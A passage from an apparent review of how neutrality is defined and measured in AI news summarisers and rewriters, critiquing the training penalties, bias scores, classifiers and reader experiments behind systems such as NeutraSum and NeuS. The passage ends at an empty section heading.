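In NeutraSum, their summarising system from 2025, Liu, Luo and colleagues turn the equal-distance rule into a penalty:

$$L_{ED} = \left|\text{sim}(L, S) - \text{sim}(R, S)\right|$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $S$ are lists of numbers that represent left-wing articles, right-wing articles and the summary. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the summary has a similarity of 0.8 to the left and 0.6 to the right, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty is 0 if both similarities are 0.8, but also if both are 0.1, so an irrelevant text gets a perfect score.

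A second penalty rewards the system for being close to the roundup, $Y$, and far from both sides:

$$L_{Con} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(S,Y)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(S,L)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(S,R)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(S,Y)/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The table below gives both penalties for four invented texts, with $\tau = 1$:

| Text | Similarity to left | Similarity to right | Similarity to roundup | Equal-distance penalty | Second penalty |
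|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Slightly closer to the left | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Similar only to the roundup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.10 |

The equal-distance penalty is the same for the irrelevant text as for two relevant ones, and higher for the relevant text that leans slightly left. The second penalty ranks the irrelevant text last, but only because that text does not resemble the roundup. A third penalty, weighted equally with the other two, trains the system to reproduce the roundup's words. In practice, then, the system depends on the roundup to keep the summary on the subject.

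Liu, Luo and colleagues also apply the equal-distance rule in a way that weakens it. The left-wing and right-wing articles used for comparison come from a separate collection and need not be about the same event. The system might compare a summary about abortion with a left-wing article about the climate and a right-wing article about abortion. The summary would resemble the right-wing article more because they share a subject, and the penalty would treat this as a lean to the right. Their formulas also define $S$ as the system's internal representation of the three source articles, from which it then writes the summary. The rule therefore never measures the distance of the finished text.

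NeutraSum improved only slightly on NeuS-Title. On the researchers' own measure of emotional words, where lower is better, NeutraSum scored 2.88 and NeuS-Title 2.90. The source articles scored 3.78 and the roundups 2.34. Without the equal-distance penalty, NeutraSum's score rose to 3.08, so the penalty may help a little despite its flaws.

One printed example concerns a trip to Chicago that Joe Biden cancelled in September 2021. The right-wing article attributed the cancellation to stalled negotiations over the Democrats' infrastructure legislation, and the AllSides roundup gave a similar reason. In NeutraSum's summary, Biden cancelled the trip "amid a partisan divide over federal funding and an extension to the debt ceiling". The summary joins the beginning of the right-wing article to a phrase from the centre article, which was about a possible government shutdown. Liu, Luo and colleagues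 describe this as combining objective sentences from the two. Each half is calmly worded and comes from a real article, but together they suggest that Biden cancelled because of a dispute between the parties rather than trouble over the Democrats' own bills.

### Whether the roundup is a better target

Liu, Luo and colleagues criticise the system that Liu, Jia and Vosoughi built, objecting that a centre stance is not the same as freedom from bias. They cite AllSides' explanation of its ratings in support. Their criticism is correct for the headlines, but it does not go far enough for the full articles, because the audience labels used for those were even further removed from the text.

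The paper rejects centre ratings but calls the AllSides roundup a "bias-free target" and an "ideal reference for learning". AllSides issues the ratings and also writes the roundups, so the roundups may have the same problem that the paper found in the ratings.

A system that learns from AllSides roundups is not simply learning to copy centre outlets. A centre rating describes an outlet, whereas a roundup is a text that someone wrote to be fair to both sides. AllSides staff also don't treat centre coverage as the standard. Their roundup on the Texas abortion law reports that "left- and center-rated sources" often framed the law as controversial and overly restrictive.

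Liu, Luo and colleagues offer little evidence that roundups are free of bias. They say that media experts write the roundups and that the roundups score lowest for emotional language, but experts can be biased, and a low score shows only that the wording is calm. The Biden example also contradicts their analysis. They criticise the right-wing article for using "stalled" because it suggests that Biden and the Democrats were not fully in control, yet the roundup also says that the negotiations "have stalled". Either the roundup they treat as ideal is slanted too, or the word is accurate and the right-wing article was entitled to use it.

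AllSides also chooses which events to cover and which articles represent the left, the centre and the right. If its staff consistently overlook some kind of fact, the system will learn to overlook it too. Training on the roundup avoids equating "centre" with "neutral", but it replaces the rating with the judgement of a small group of writers at the same company. To test that judgement, researchers could remove the AllSides name from a sample of roundups and ask people with different politics to mark any bias they find.

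Lee and colleagues claim less for their own use of the roundup. They say they aim for a comprehensive summary of articles with different leanings, "instead of trying to generate a gold standard 'neutral' article". They also recommend showing readers the original sources with each summary.

This is sensible advice for anyone using the system, but it doesn't change how the system learns. Training treats the roundup as the one correct text for each event and penalises the model for failing to predict its words. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues also describe the roundup as a neutral summary that gives readers a "bias-free understanding" of an issue, which is a much stronger claim.

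### What the systems of 2026 inherit

Newer systems can use more capable language models and explain their edits, but their standard of neutrality still comes partly from older datasets.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns a Reddit discussion into a news article. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, identifies the main topics and produces opinions that agree or disagree with a statement. The system summarises each side, merges the two summaries and expands the result into an article. The merging instructions require both perspectives to be "equally represented".

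That is the equal-space definition of neutrality, so it risks false balance on factual questions. The model may also add to the disagreement, since some prompts call for as many opinions as possible "from different people". A view nobody in the discussion held could then take up half the summary.

AutoJourn uses different standards to edit the finished article. A detector highlights suspect sentences, based on what it learned from BABE, the collection of sentences that trained students had labelled as biased or unbiased. A second program suggests a neutral version, based on the Wikipedia corrections that Pryzant and colleagues collected. If that version is not neutral enough, a GPT model generates another.

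The printed edits come from an article about trade between the United States and China. "Contentious dynamics" becomes "dynamics", "serves as a poignant example of" becomes "illustrates", and "a careful blend of diplomacy" becomes "a blend of diplomacy". These changes make the prose plainer, and a Wikipedia editor might well approve of them. But "contentious" fairly describes a trade war, and it is hard to see which side "careful" favoured. None of the three edits affects how the article treats supporters and opponents of tariffs. Ghosh and colleagues report that rewriting reduced the estimated probability of bias by 82% to 92%, as measured by the same detector that had flagged the sentences.

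*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that marks biased phrases, classifies them, rates their severity, explains each decision and proposes a replacement. The toolkit also rewrites the whole text. It uses two versions of Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models, which the researchers trained further on a "purpose-built" dataset. They do not explain in the paper who wrote the neutral versions in that dataset or what instructions the writers followed, so it is unclear what the models learned to treat as neutral.

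Radwan and colleagues tested the toolkit on 350 sentences from BABE, half of them biased, using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as a judge. The larger of their two models removed about 61% of the bias, by GPT-4o-mini's estimate. They advise people to use the toolkit as an assistant, not a final authority on neutrality, because the same phrase can mean different things in different communities.

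The table shows where each part of the two systems gets its standard:

| Part of the system | What it treats as neutral | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| AutoJourn's merged summary | Equal room for both sides | The researchers, in a prompt |
| AutoJourn's rewriter | Sentences after a neutrality edit | Wikipedia editors, 2004–2019 |
| AutoJourn's backup rewriter | Whatever a GPT model considers neutral | The developers and training data of that model |
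| AutoJourn's detector | Sentences that BABE labels unbiased | Trained students |
| UnBias-Plus's models | Rewrites in their training data | Not explained in the paper |
| UnBias-Plus's test | BABE's labels and a model's judgement | Trained students and GPT-4o-mini |

Neither system uses centre ratings directly, but the ratings may still have an indirect influence. Nearly half of BABE's sentences come from *MBIC*, which drew on centre outlets mainly for unbiased examples. Students relabelled these sentences, so the outlet's rating did not decide the label. But if the unbiased sentences still come disproportionately from centre outlets, a detector could learn to treat those outlets' house style as a sign of neutrality. AutoJourn's editing tool would then leave sentences in that style alone and concentrate on the others.

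## How automatic neutrality scores have been checked

Researchers who build rewriting or summarising systems need to compare hundreds of outputs, so they usually rely on scores that a program can calculate. Some scores count emotional words, and others come from a classifier or from the model's own answers to a political questionnaire. There is some evidence for each kind of score, but less than its precision suggests.

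### The NeuS score, step by step

Lee and colleagues designed the best-known score for their NeuS summariser. It uses a VAD lexicon and the AllSides roundup for the same event, and lower is better:

1. Remove every word of the summary that also appears in the roundup.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those that are clearly pleasant (valence above 0.65) or clearly unpleasant (below 0.35).
3. Add up the arousal values of the words that are left.
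4. Do this for every event in the test set and take the average.

If $S$ is the set of words in the summary, $R$ the set of words in the roundup, $v$ valence and $a$ arousal, the score for one summary is

$$B(S,R) = \sum_{\substack{w \in S,\; w \notin R \\ v(w) > 0.65 \text{ or } v(w) < 0.35}} a(w)$$

Lee and colleagues preferred a word list to a neural network because anyone can see which words raised the score, and because a list can distinguish near-synonyms such as "dead" and "murdered".

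Take the roundup on the Texas abortion law and an invented summary: "The controversial law, a blow to women, allows private citizens to sue." Liu, Luo and colleagues print lexicon values for four of these words:

| Word | Valence | Arousal | In the roundup? | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| controversial | 0.27 | 0.89 | Yes | 0 |
| blow | 0.32 | 0.75 | No | 0.75 |
| allows | 0.70 | 0.43 | Yes | 0 |
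| sue | 0.22 | 0.73 | Yes | 0 |

All four words are charged enough to count, and their arousal values add up to 2.80. But the summary scores 0.75, because "blow" is the only word in the sentence that does not appear in the roundup. "Controversial" has the highest arousal of the four but adds nothing to the score, because the AllSides writer mentioned that some outlets "framed the law as controversial". Comparing word lists does not show that the writer was reporting other people's description, whereas the summary uses it without attribution.

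If the summary said "curb" instead of "blow", it would get a perfect score of zero, because "curb" has a valence of 0.47. "Stalled", at 0.37, would also add nothing to Lee and colleagues' score, even though they use the word as an example of lexical bias.

### Blind spots in the formula

Deleting words from a summary can only remove terms from the sum, and no term is negative. So if $S'$ is what remains of $S$ after a deletion,

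$$B(S',R) \le B(S,R)$$

Leaving out a passage therefore never worsens the score, whichever side the omission hurts, and improves it if the passage contained charged words. An empty summary gets zero, the best possible score, and so does any text that uses only words from the roundup, even a false statement such as "The law allows women to sue private citizens".

One of the printed examples shows how this could matter. In 2019 the State Department stopped Gordon Sondland, the US ambassador to the European Union, from testifying in the impeachment inquiry into Trump. The roundup mentions both the clash with Democrats and Trump's description of the hearing as a "kangaroo court". The summary from NeuS-Title, the best-scoring system, gives the Democrats' accusation and leaves out Trump's reply. NeuSFT, the version trained without headlines, leaves out the accusation and quotes Trump at length,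 including his praise of Sondland as "a really good man and great American". Neither omission affects the score, but words such as "good" and "great" probably do, so a summary can score worse for quoting a politician who speaks colourfully than for leaving that politician out.

Length also affects the score, which is a total rather than an average per word. Two summarisers that Lee and colleagues tested, PegasusMulti and BARTMulti, scored 7.51 and 8.61, against 2.53 for NeuS-Title. Lee and colleagues suspect that invented content raised the two higher scores, and they did find some. But these systems also wrote much more, which probably explains part of the difference between PegasusMulti and NeuS-Title. In an example about Trump's tax returns, PegasusMulti produced seven sentences and NeuSFT one.

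### Overlap with a reference

Researchers usually guard against empty or irrelevant summaries by measuring their overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. BLEU measures how much of the summary's wording appears in the reference. Lee and colleagues report both measures alongside their bias score.

The same group had met the problem a year earlier. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation*, the bias score was the share of outputs that contained at least one passage annotators had marked as biased in the source articles. The paper points out that random text would do very well on this. One summariser had the lowest bias of all, 6%, mainly because it wrote about one sentence per event. The team therefore multiplied the two measures:

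$$\text{Neutral score} = \text{ROUGE-1 recall} \times (1 - \text{bias})$$

The one-sentence summariser had a recall of only 7.79, so its final score was 7.79 × 0.94 = 7.32, while the best system reached 36.08. This solves the problem of short outputs but lets extra overlap make up for extra bias, which is hard to justify. A system with 42% bias and a recall of 38.11 scored 22.10, almost the same as the 22.03 for a system with 54% bias and a recall of 47.90. The bias score also looks for exact matches, so it misses biased remarks that a system has paraphrased.

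High overlap is not evidence of neutrality. LexRank, the simple program that copied the remark about Democrats being "desperate to take down" Trump, had higher recall than NeuS-Title (39% against 36%). Lee and colleagues conclude that a good summary need not be neutral.

Recall also rises with length. NeutraSum has a recall of 53%, far above NeuS-Title, but its BLEU score is about the same (11.99 against 12.05). NeutraSum is set to produce summaries of 100 to 250 words or word pieces, while the printed NeuS-Title summaries are one or two sentences long. The extra length may account for much of the difference in recall.

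Overlap scores are useful for catching summaries that go off topic. They cannot reveal a fault in the reference, because when a summary adds an important fact that the AllSides writer left out, its recall does not rise and its BLEU score falls.

### How well the NeuS score matches human judgement

Lee and colleagues compared their score with people's opinions, which many teams do not do. They took 50 pairs of machine-written summaries, each pair about one event, asked three people per pair which summary was more biased towards either side, and used the majority answer. The score matched the majority's choice for 80% of the pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of choices was 0.64.

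The annotators were graduate students from eight countries, including China, Iran, Italy and Canada, who said they had no leaning in American politics. Lee and colleagues excluded Americans to keep partisanship out of the results.

Agreement on about 40 pairs out of 50 is clearly better than the 25 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The correlation adds little because each judgement was a choice between two summaries, and when such choices split evenly, 80% agreement equals a correlation of 0.6.

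So the score is a reasonable guide to which of two summaries will strike an outsider as more biased. Several things remain open:

- Lee and colleagues do not report how far apart the scores in each pair were. Telling a summary that scores 8 from one that scores 2 is much easier than separating the top two systems, whose averages differ by 0.32.
- The annotators apparently saw the two summaries without the source articles. They could notice a loaded word, but not a missing fact that both summaries left out.
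- People from outside the United States may be less partisan, but they may also miss associations that an American would notice, such as those of "Dreamers" or "tax reform".
- Before they started, the annotators read the researchers' definition of framing bias and the headlines that had inspired the score. Agreement partly shows that they had learned the same idea of bias.
- Choosing the worse of two summaries does not establish that the better one is neutral. No value of the score marks the point where bias ends.

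*Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* reports a similar test of the earlier score, also with 50 samples and three annotators each, but the team kept only annotators who described their politics as centrist. The system with the better score received 74% of the votes. This is weaker evidence because the test compared only two systems. Centrist annotators are also poorly placed to notice a bias towards the centre.

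The system with the lowest bias score, NeuS-Title, appears to get more facts wrong than the next best, NeuSFT, so the bias score alone is not enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues measured faithfulness with FeQA, a program that generates questions about a summary and checks whether the source articles give the same answers. NeuS-Title scored 2.53 for bias and 45.95% for faithfulness, while NeuSFT scored 2.85 and 58.50%. Part of the difference in faithfulness may be due to NeuSFT often copying whole sentences, which easily pass a test of this kind. But NeuS-Title did make mistakes, such as naming the wrong congressional committee and calling the ambassador "Stondland".

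### What a classifier's verdict confirms

Liu and colleagues judged their rewritten headlines with a separate classifier, which had an F1 of 0.91 on articles it had not trained on. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and a perfect score is 1.

This is a good result, but it measures how well the classifier reproduces its AllSides and audience labels. A "neutral" classification means only that a headline resembles text with that label. Raising the F1 to 0.99 would bring the classifier closer to those labels without making it better at recognising bias.

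A system could easily achieve a high success rate if it did not have to preserve the content, so Liu and colleagues combine the success rate with a similarity score. For liberal headlines, a success rate of 0.588 and a similarity of 0.648 give an overall score of 0.617. But the program calculates similarity by pooling numbers that represent the words, without regard to their order, so "police attacked protesters" and "protesters attacked police" would count as identical.

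### Whether classifiers learn slant or outlets

Baly and colleagues tested what such programs learn. They set aside 1,200 articles from 12 outlets and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, both with and without other articles from those outlets. It labelled 79.8% of the test articles correctly with them and 36.8% without them. Giving every article the most common label would have scored 41.7%.

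In a separate test, BERT correctly identified the outlet, out of 73, for 80% of articles, even though the researchers had removed author and outlet names. It could evidently recognise an outlet by its writing and then assign the political label it had learned for that outlet.

Some of the drop on new outlets may come from the labels. If an article from a left-rated outlet has no slant, a program that used only the text would classify it as centrist, and Baly and colleagues would usually count that as an error. The labels seem to describe the outlet more than the text, since the short biographies of an outlet's Twitter followers predicted an article's label with 62.7% accuracy, much better than BERT did from the article itself.

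Baly and colleagues trained the program on articles in sets of three. Two had the same leaning but came from different outlets, and the third had another leaning but came from the same outlet as one of the pair. The program learned to place the two with the same leaning closer together. Accuracy on new outlets rose to 51.4%, a real improvement, but the program was still wrong almost half the time.

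A more powerful program would not necessarily do better. Baly and colleagues cite research on propaganda detection in which this problem was worse in more expressive models. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a popular collection of fake and real news. The fake and real articles came from different publishers, so a program could score well by recognising the publisher. According to the audit, larger models and more data of the same kind do not remove that error, so researchers have to change the data or the way they test.

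Classifiers do not always rely on recognising the outlet, however. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) trained a classifier on 182,538 news links that American politicians had posted on Twitter. They labelled each article by the party of the politician who shared it rather than by a rating of the outlet. Accuracy averaged 83.1% when the training data included the test outlets and 76.9% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance accuracy would be 50%.

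Boxell and colleagues also compared the program's results with ratings from people who did not know which outlet had published an article. Of the articles these people considered clearly partisan, the program put more than 70% on the correct side. Liu and colleagues' classifier lacks this kind of outside check.

Even so, this program could not show that a text is neutral. It has only two classes, Republican and Democratic, and it learned what politicians find worth sharing. A Democrat might well share a plain, accurate report of a Republican's bribery conviction, and the program would learn to associate such reports with Democrats.

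Labels for individual texts do not guarantee that a program learns to recognise subtle bias either. Banik and colleagues trained classifiers on texts about Israel and Palestine that people had labelled one by one. The gains came mainly from texts with openly positive or negative wording, and even the best models struggled when the bias was implicit or depended on context.

### NeutraSum's emotional scores

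Liu, Luo and colleagues evaluate their summariser with a different word count. A language model picks out the words in a summary that express an attitude towards its main subject, and the researchers look those words up in a VAD lexicon. They do not remove words that also appear in the roundup, so the roundup gets a score of its own.

NeutraSum's valence score of 2.88 is practically tied with those of NeuSFT (2.89) and NeuS-Title (2.90), although Liu, Luo and colleagues present NeutraSum as the best of the systems. Their paper gives no margin of error. The three scores differ from each other by at most 0.02, but each is at least 0.54 above the roundups' 2.34.

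The valence score is odd because it appears to just add up the words' pleasantness ratings. "Desperately", at 0.083, would then add less to the supposed bias than "blow", at 0.32, although "desperately" is more negative. The charged words in NeutraSum's summaries account for only 1.07 of its 2.88 points. The rest seems to come from words that the researchers' thresholds class as neutral.

Comparing the two teams' measures is a useful test, since both claim to capture emotional bias and both use the same kind of lexicon:

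| Summariser | NeuS score (arousal) | Liu, Luo and colleagues' arousal score | Liu, Luo and colleagues' valence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-Title | 2.53 | 1.81 | 2.90 |
| NeuSFT | 2.85 | 1.82 | 2.89 |
| BARTCNN | 3.32 | 1.98 | 3.53 |
| LexRank | 4.76 | 1.99 | 2.92 |
| PegasusMulti | 7.51 | 1.75 | 2.96 |
| BARTMulti | 8.61 | 2.03 | 3.13 |

PegasusMulti ranks second worst on the NeuS score and best of the six on the other arousal score. BARTCNN ranks third best on the NeuS score and worst on valence. The teams used different test samples from AllSides, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes in rank. At least one of these measures must be measuring something other than framing bias, such as length.

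Liu, Luo and colleagues write in their appendix that "there is no clear relation between sentiment and political polarity". If so, a low emotional score is weak evidence that a summary favours neither side.

### A political questionnaire for a summariser

The same paper also uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each with zero in the middle.

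NeutraSum scored −0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social axis, which is slightly left and somewhat authoritarian. When Liu, Luo and colleagues removed the equal-distance penalty, the economic score moved to 0.38. The new score is exactly as far from the middle as the old one, but they describe the change as a drift that shows why the penalty is necessary.

These differences are also small. The test's makers keep its scoring secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed it by submitting many sets of answers. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, and changing a social answer moves it by 0.47. The drift from −0.38 to 0.38 is 0.76 points, less than the average effect of reversing one economic answer.

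Larger differences appeared when Liu, Luo and colleagues changed the weights of the three training penalties. The social score was 2.41 with equal weights and −3.74, well into the libertarian half, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Yet the overlap between the summaries and the roundups hardly changed (52.9% and 53.7%). The signs may be misprints, because the paper gives another of these scores as −3.95 in a table and 3.96 in the text. If the signs are correct, the model's apparent position on the social scale reversed while its summaries stayed much the same by this measure. The researchers chose the final weights partly because those weights gave the best result on this test, so that result is not an independent check.

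Liu, Luo and colleagues call the test an auxiliary tool and say that it does not measure bias in any particular summary. They assume that a model with strong political opinions is more likely to produce writing that reflects them. That may be true, but they do not test it, and a journalist with firm opinions can write a fair report. It is also unclear what it means for a program trained to summarize news articles to agree that the rich pay too much tax.

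The test has problems even for models that can hold a conversation. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 papers that had given it to language models, and found that 10 used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers. When they gave the test to ten models of the time without forcing a choice, every model often failed to give a valid answer, and four never gave one. In a sample of these invalid answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides. A neutrality test should measure this behaviour, but this test has no neutral option and so can't record it.

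Small changes in wording also changed the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. It stayed in the same quarter of the chart throughout, so its rough direction was more stable than its exact position.

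Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general model into a summariser, can also shift the results. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that it changed scores significantly, sometimes in counter-intuitive ways. This is a particular problem for NeutraSum because all the systems in its comparison that took the questionnaire had been fine-tuned.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, though it accepts that the test forces complex beliefs into a fixed format. It also cites research in which models leaned in the same direction on several different questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for using the test to study the opinions that chatbots express. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) offers a broader alternative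 that uses thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. Neither method would show whether a summary of a news story is fair. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on what people use them for, which in this case means reading the summaries the models write.

### Checks that a sound score would pass

Researchers could find most of these faults before using a score, and the necessary checks are fairly cheap.

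Checks of a neutrality score could begin with texts that no reader would accept as a summary, such as an empty page, a soup recipe, the reference with its words in random order, and a good summary with the two sides' roles swapped. A sound score should rank all of them below an ordinary summary. The NeuS score gives a perfect score of zero to at least the empty page and the shuffled reference. Multiplying by recall, as in the group's earlier score, fixes the problem for the empty page but not for the shuffled reference, which has perfect recall.

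Researchers could test whether a score detects informational bias by taking summaries that readers on both sides consider fair and deleting one fact that matters to the left or to the right. For example, they might cut the sentence about protesters being removed from an account of Trump's church visit. The score should get worse by a similar amount whichever side the fact matters to, and should change much less when the deleted detail is equally long but trivial. The NeuS score cannot pass this test because, as the inequality above shows, no deletion can make it worse.

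Classifiers should be tested on articles from outlets that are not in their training data. It would also help to test them on articles whose leaning differs from their outlet's, such as the Huffington Post articles in BASIL that annotators called centrist. A classifier that has only memorised outlets will get most of these wrong.

Finally, a score that depends on a reference needs a second reference, written independently by someone outside AllSides. If switching references changes the ranking of the systems, the score is measuring one writer's choices. In the Texas example, a second writer might describe the law without the word "controversial". If that were the only relevant difference, the same invented summary would score 1.64 instead of 0.75.

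## What experiments with readers show

In an experiment published in 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same excerpts from American television news about a massacre in Beirut in September 1982. A Lebanese Christian militia had killed civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps while Israeli forces controlled the surrounding area, and people disagreed bitterly about Israel's responsibility. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Each group also expected neutral viewers to think less of its side after watching.

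Psychologists call this tendency the hostile media effect. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports that later research has found it across topics, media formats and countries.

The two groups in the 1985 experiment cannot both have been right about which way the broadcasts leaned, though this doesn't prove that the broadcasts were neutral. This is a problem for measuring bias by asking readers, because when a partisan calls a text biased, the bias may be in the text or in the reader, and the rating alone doesn't show which. If both sides complain, the text may be fair, or it may treat both sides badly. Averaging the complaints can't distinguish these cases, because they cancel out in both.

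Readers also react to the name of the outlet. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers attributed identical news content to different outlets, such as Fox and CNN, and the attribution strongly influenced how much bias people saw in the content.

### Ratings of rewritten news

Researchers who built the early rewriting systems asked people to judge the results. In *Political Depolarization of News Articles Using Attribute-aware Word Embeddings*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a program to replace politically charged words in 99 news stories with more neutral ones. According to 161 testers, the program removed the slant from 78% of paragraphs when it worked alone and from 90% when a person helped. Most testers also thought the rest of the content was preserved.

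The testers compared the new text with the original. Their ratings are good evidence that the edits were noticeable and went in the intended direction, but someone who has just read a harsher version may accept a slanted text as neutral. Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, describe what appears to be the same word-replacement method in their 2021 paper on rewriting headlines and articles. They write that it "cannot neutralize polarity" and object that it looks for slant only in individual words.

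Liu and colleagues report that, according to human raters, their system could neutralise or reverse an article's slant without making it harder to read. Readability is worth checking, but a readable rewrite can still change the meaning, as the system's "neutral" headline about Trump's immigration plan did by turning a bargain into an ultimatum.

### Replacing charged words

Feroz and Kunst point out that readers can accept that an article uses neutral language and still distrust it. In two experiments, they therefore asked people whether a headline was biased, whether they trusted it, whether it told the whole story, and whether they would be open to considering the article's perspective.

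They used opinion headlines from MSNBC, the liberal news channel now called MS NOW, each with a line of description. They collected 20 in April 2025 and kept the 10 that a group of conservatives had found least trustworthy. For the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini model replaced emotionally charged words with milder ones and kept the sentence structure. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate".

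The new headline still accuses Trump of permitting discrimination, which a conservative reader would presumably dispute. It is also less accurate, because the article is about an executive order, which does more than criticise a law.

When 100 Republicans or conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side, they rated the originals 63.1 out of 100 for bias against conservatives and the edited versions 59.4. The difference was statistically significant, but these readers still saw the edited headlines as far from unbiased.

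In the experiment, a separate group of 176 Republicans saw only one version of each headline, chosen at random. The edits had no significant effect on any of the four judgements. Perceived bias fell by an estimated 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and trust rose by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

These results may be consistent with each other. The drop of 3.7 points out of 100 in the side-by-side test equals about 0.22 points on the 0–6 scale, and the experiment's margin of error for perceived bias runs from a drop of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04. An effect that large is therefore just possible, but the experiment's best estimate is less than half of it. People normally read only one version of a headline, so the experiment is the better guide to what an edit would achieve in practice. This is also a reason for caution about other side-by-side tests, including the one Lee and colleagues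 used to support their bias score.

### Neutral, or adapted to conservatives

For the second experiment, Feroz and Kunst had the model rephrase the same ten headlines more freely. After excluding 19 people who failed attention checks, they analysed answers from 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. This time, conservatives found the new versions less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, and were more open to the articles' perspective. Liberals' trust also rose slightly, by 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, and they did not rate the new headlines lower on any of the four questions.

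Feroz and Kunst conclude that framing matters more than the choice of individual words. That may be right, and it fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that most of the bias in news articles is informational. But besides calling for deeper rewriting, the new instructions asked for a version that "aligns with a conservative communication style", which the word-replacement instructions had not done. The improvement among conservatives might come from the deeper rewriting, the conservative style or both.

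The instructions describe adapting text to an audience, so the result may not be neutral. If a model rewrote Fox News headlines in a liberal style and liberals then trusted them more, few people would take that as proof that the headlines were neutral.

Liberals saw no more bias against their side in the new headlines than in the originals, which is some evidence that the new headlines were not simply conservative. But the originals leaned liberal, so the headlines could probably move some distance to the right before liberals felt unfairly treated.

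In the printed example, the new headline says that Trump's order is "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the new description says that it "could permit" discriminatory practices. Presenting a disputed accusation as an accusation is reasonable, although "viewed as" leaves out who holds the view. The new description also mentions a plan to "simplify hiring regulations", which Feroz and Kunst call the policy's stated purpose. The original headline and description do not mention that purpose, and the instructions prohibited adding facts. Supplying one side's justification goes beyond removing bias from the wording, even if a fair article might well include it.

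Other conservatives who compared the two versions detected a changed factual claim in 38% of their judgements, compared with 24% for the word replacements. The effects on readers stayed about the same when Feroz and Kunst adjusted for people's ratings of how similar each pair was in meaning, so changes in meaning probably don't explain the whole improvement.

It is also unclear whether an opinion headline should be neutral, since it is partly meant to tell readers what the author thinks. If the headline becomes milder while the article stays the same, a reader may open the article expecting a different argument. Feroz and Kunst tested only headlines and descriptions, and they warn that the effect might disappear when people notice the mismatch.

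A clearer test would compare three equally deep rewrites, one instructed to use a conservative style, one a liberal style and one a neutral style. If conservatives trusted the neutral version as much as the conservative one, the result could be explained without adaptation. Researchers could repeat the test with headlines from a conservative outlet.

### Real and simulated readers

Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments with simulated readers. They gave o3-mini the age, gender, race and survey scores of each real participant and had it answer as that person. The table shows how much the edits changed the average answer among conservatives. Bias is rated from 0 to 6 and the other judgements from 1 to 7.

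| Judgement | Word replacement: people | Word replacement: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to the perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

All the effects in the table are statistically significant except those of word replacement on real people. A team that had tested word replacement only on simulated readers would have concluded that it worked on every measure.

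Five more OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, made the same mistake in the first experiment. In the second, GPT-5 produced the largest overestimates on three of the four judgements, so within this group a newer model was not more accurate. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, but they did not. Radwan and colleagues used one of the six, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how much bias UnBias-Plus had removed. Judging a text is a different task from imitating a reader, but both require the model to estimate what people find biased.

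The simulations were also wrong about which people would respond. Reframing had the most effect on real people who distrusted the media, but among simulated conservatives it raised trust most in those who already trusted the media. The simulations also predicted that reframing would work better on people with a strong political identity, but the researchers found no such pattern in the human data.

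One cause may be that the models gave too little weight to what readers already knew. Real Republicans in the first experiment trusted a headline more if they had recently seen news about its subject. A typical difference in familiarity (one standard deviation) went with 0.87 points more trust, a far larger difference than any edit made. For the simulated readers, the same difference in familiarity went with only 0.03 points more trust.

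### Which way readers think chatbots lean

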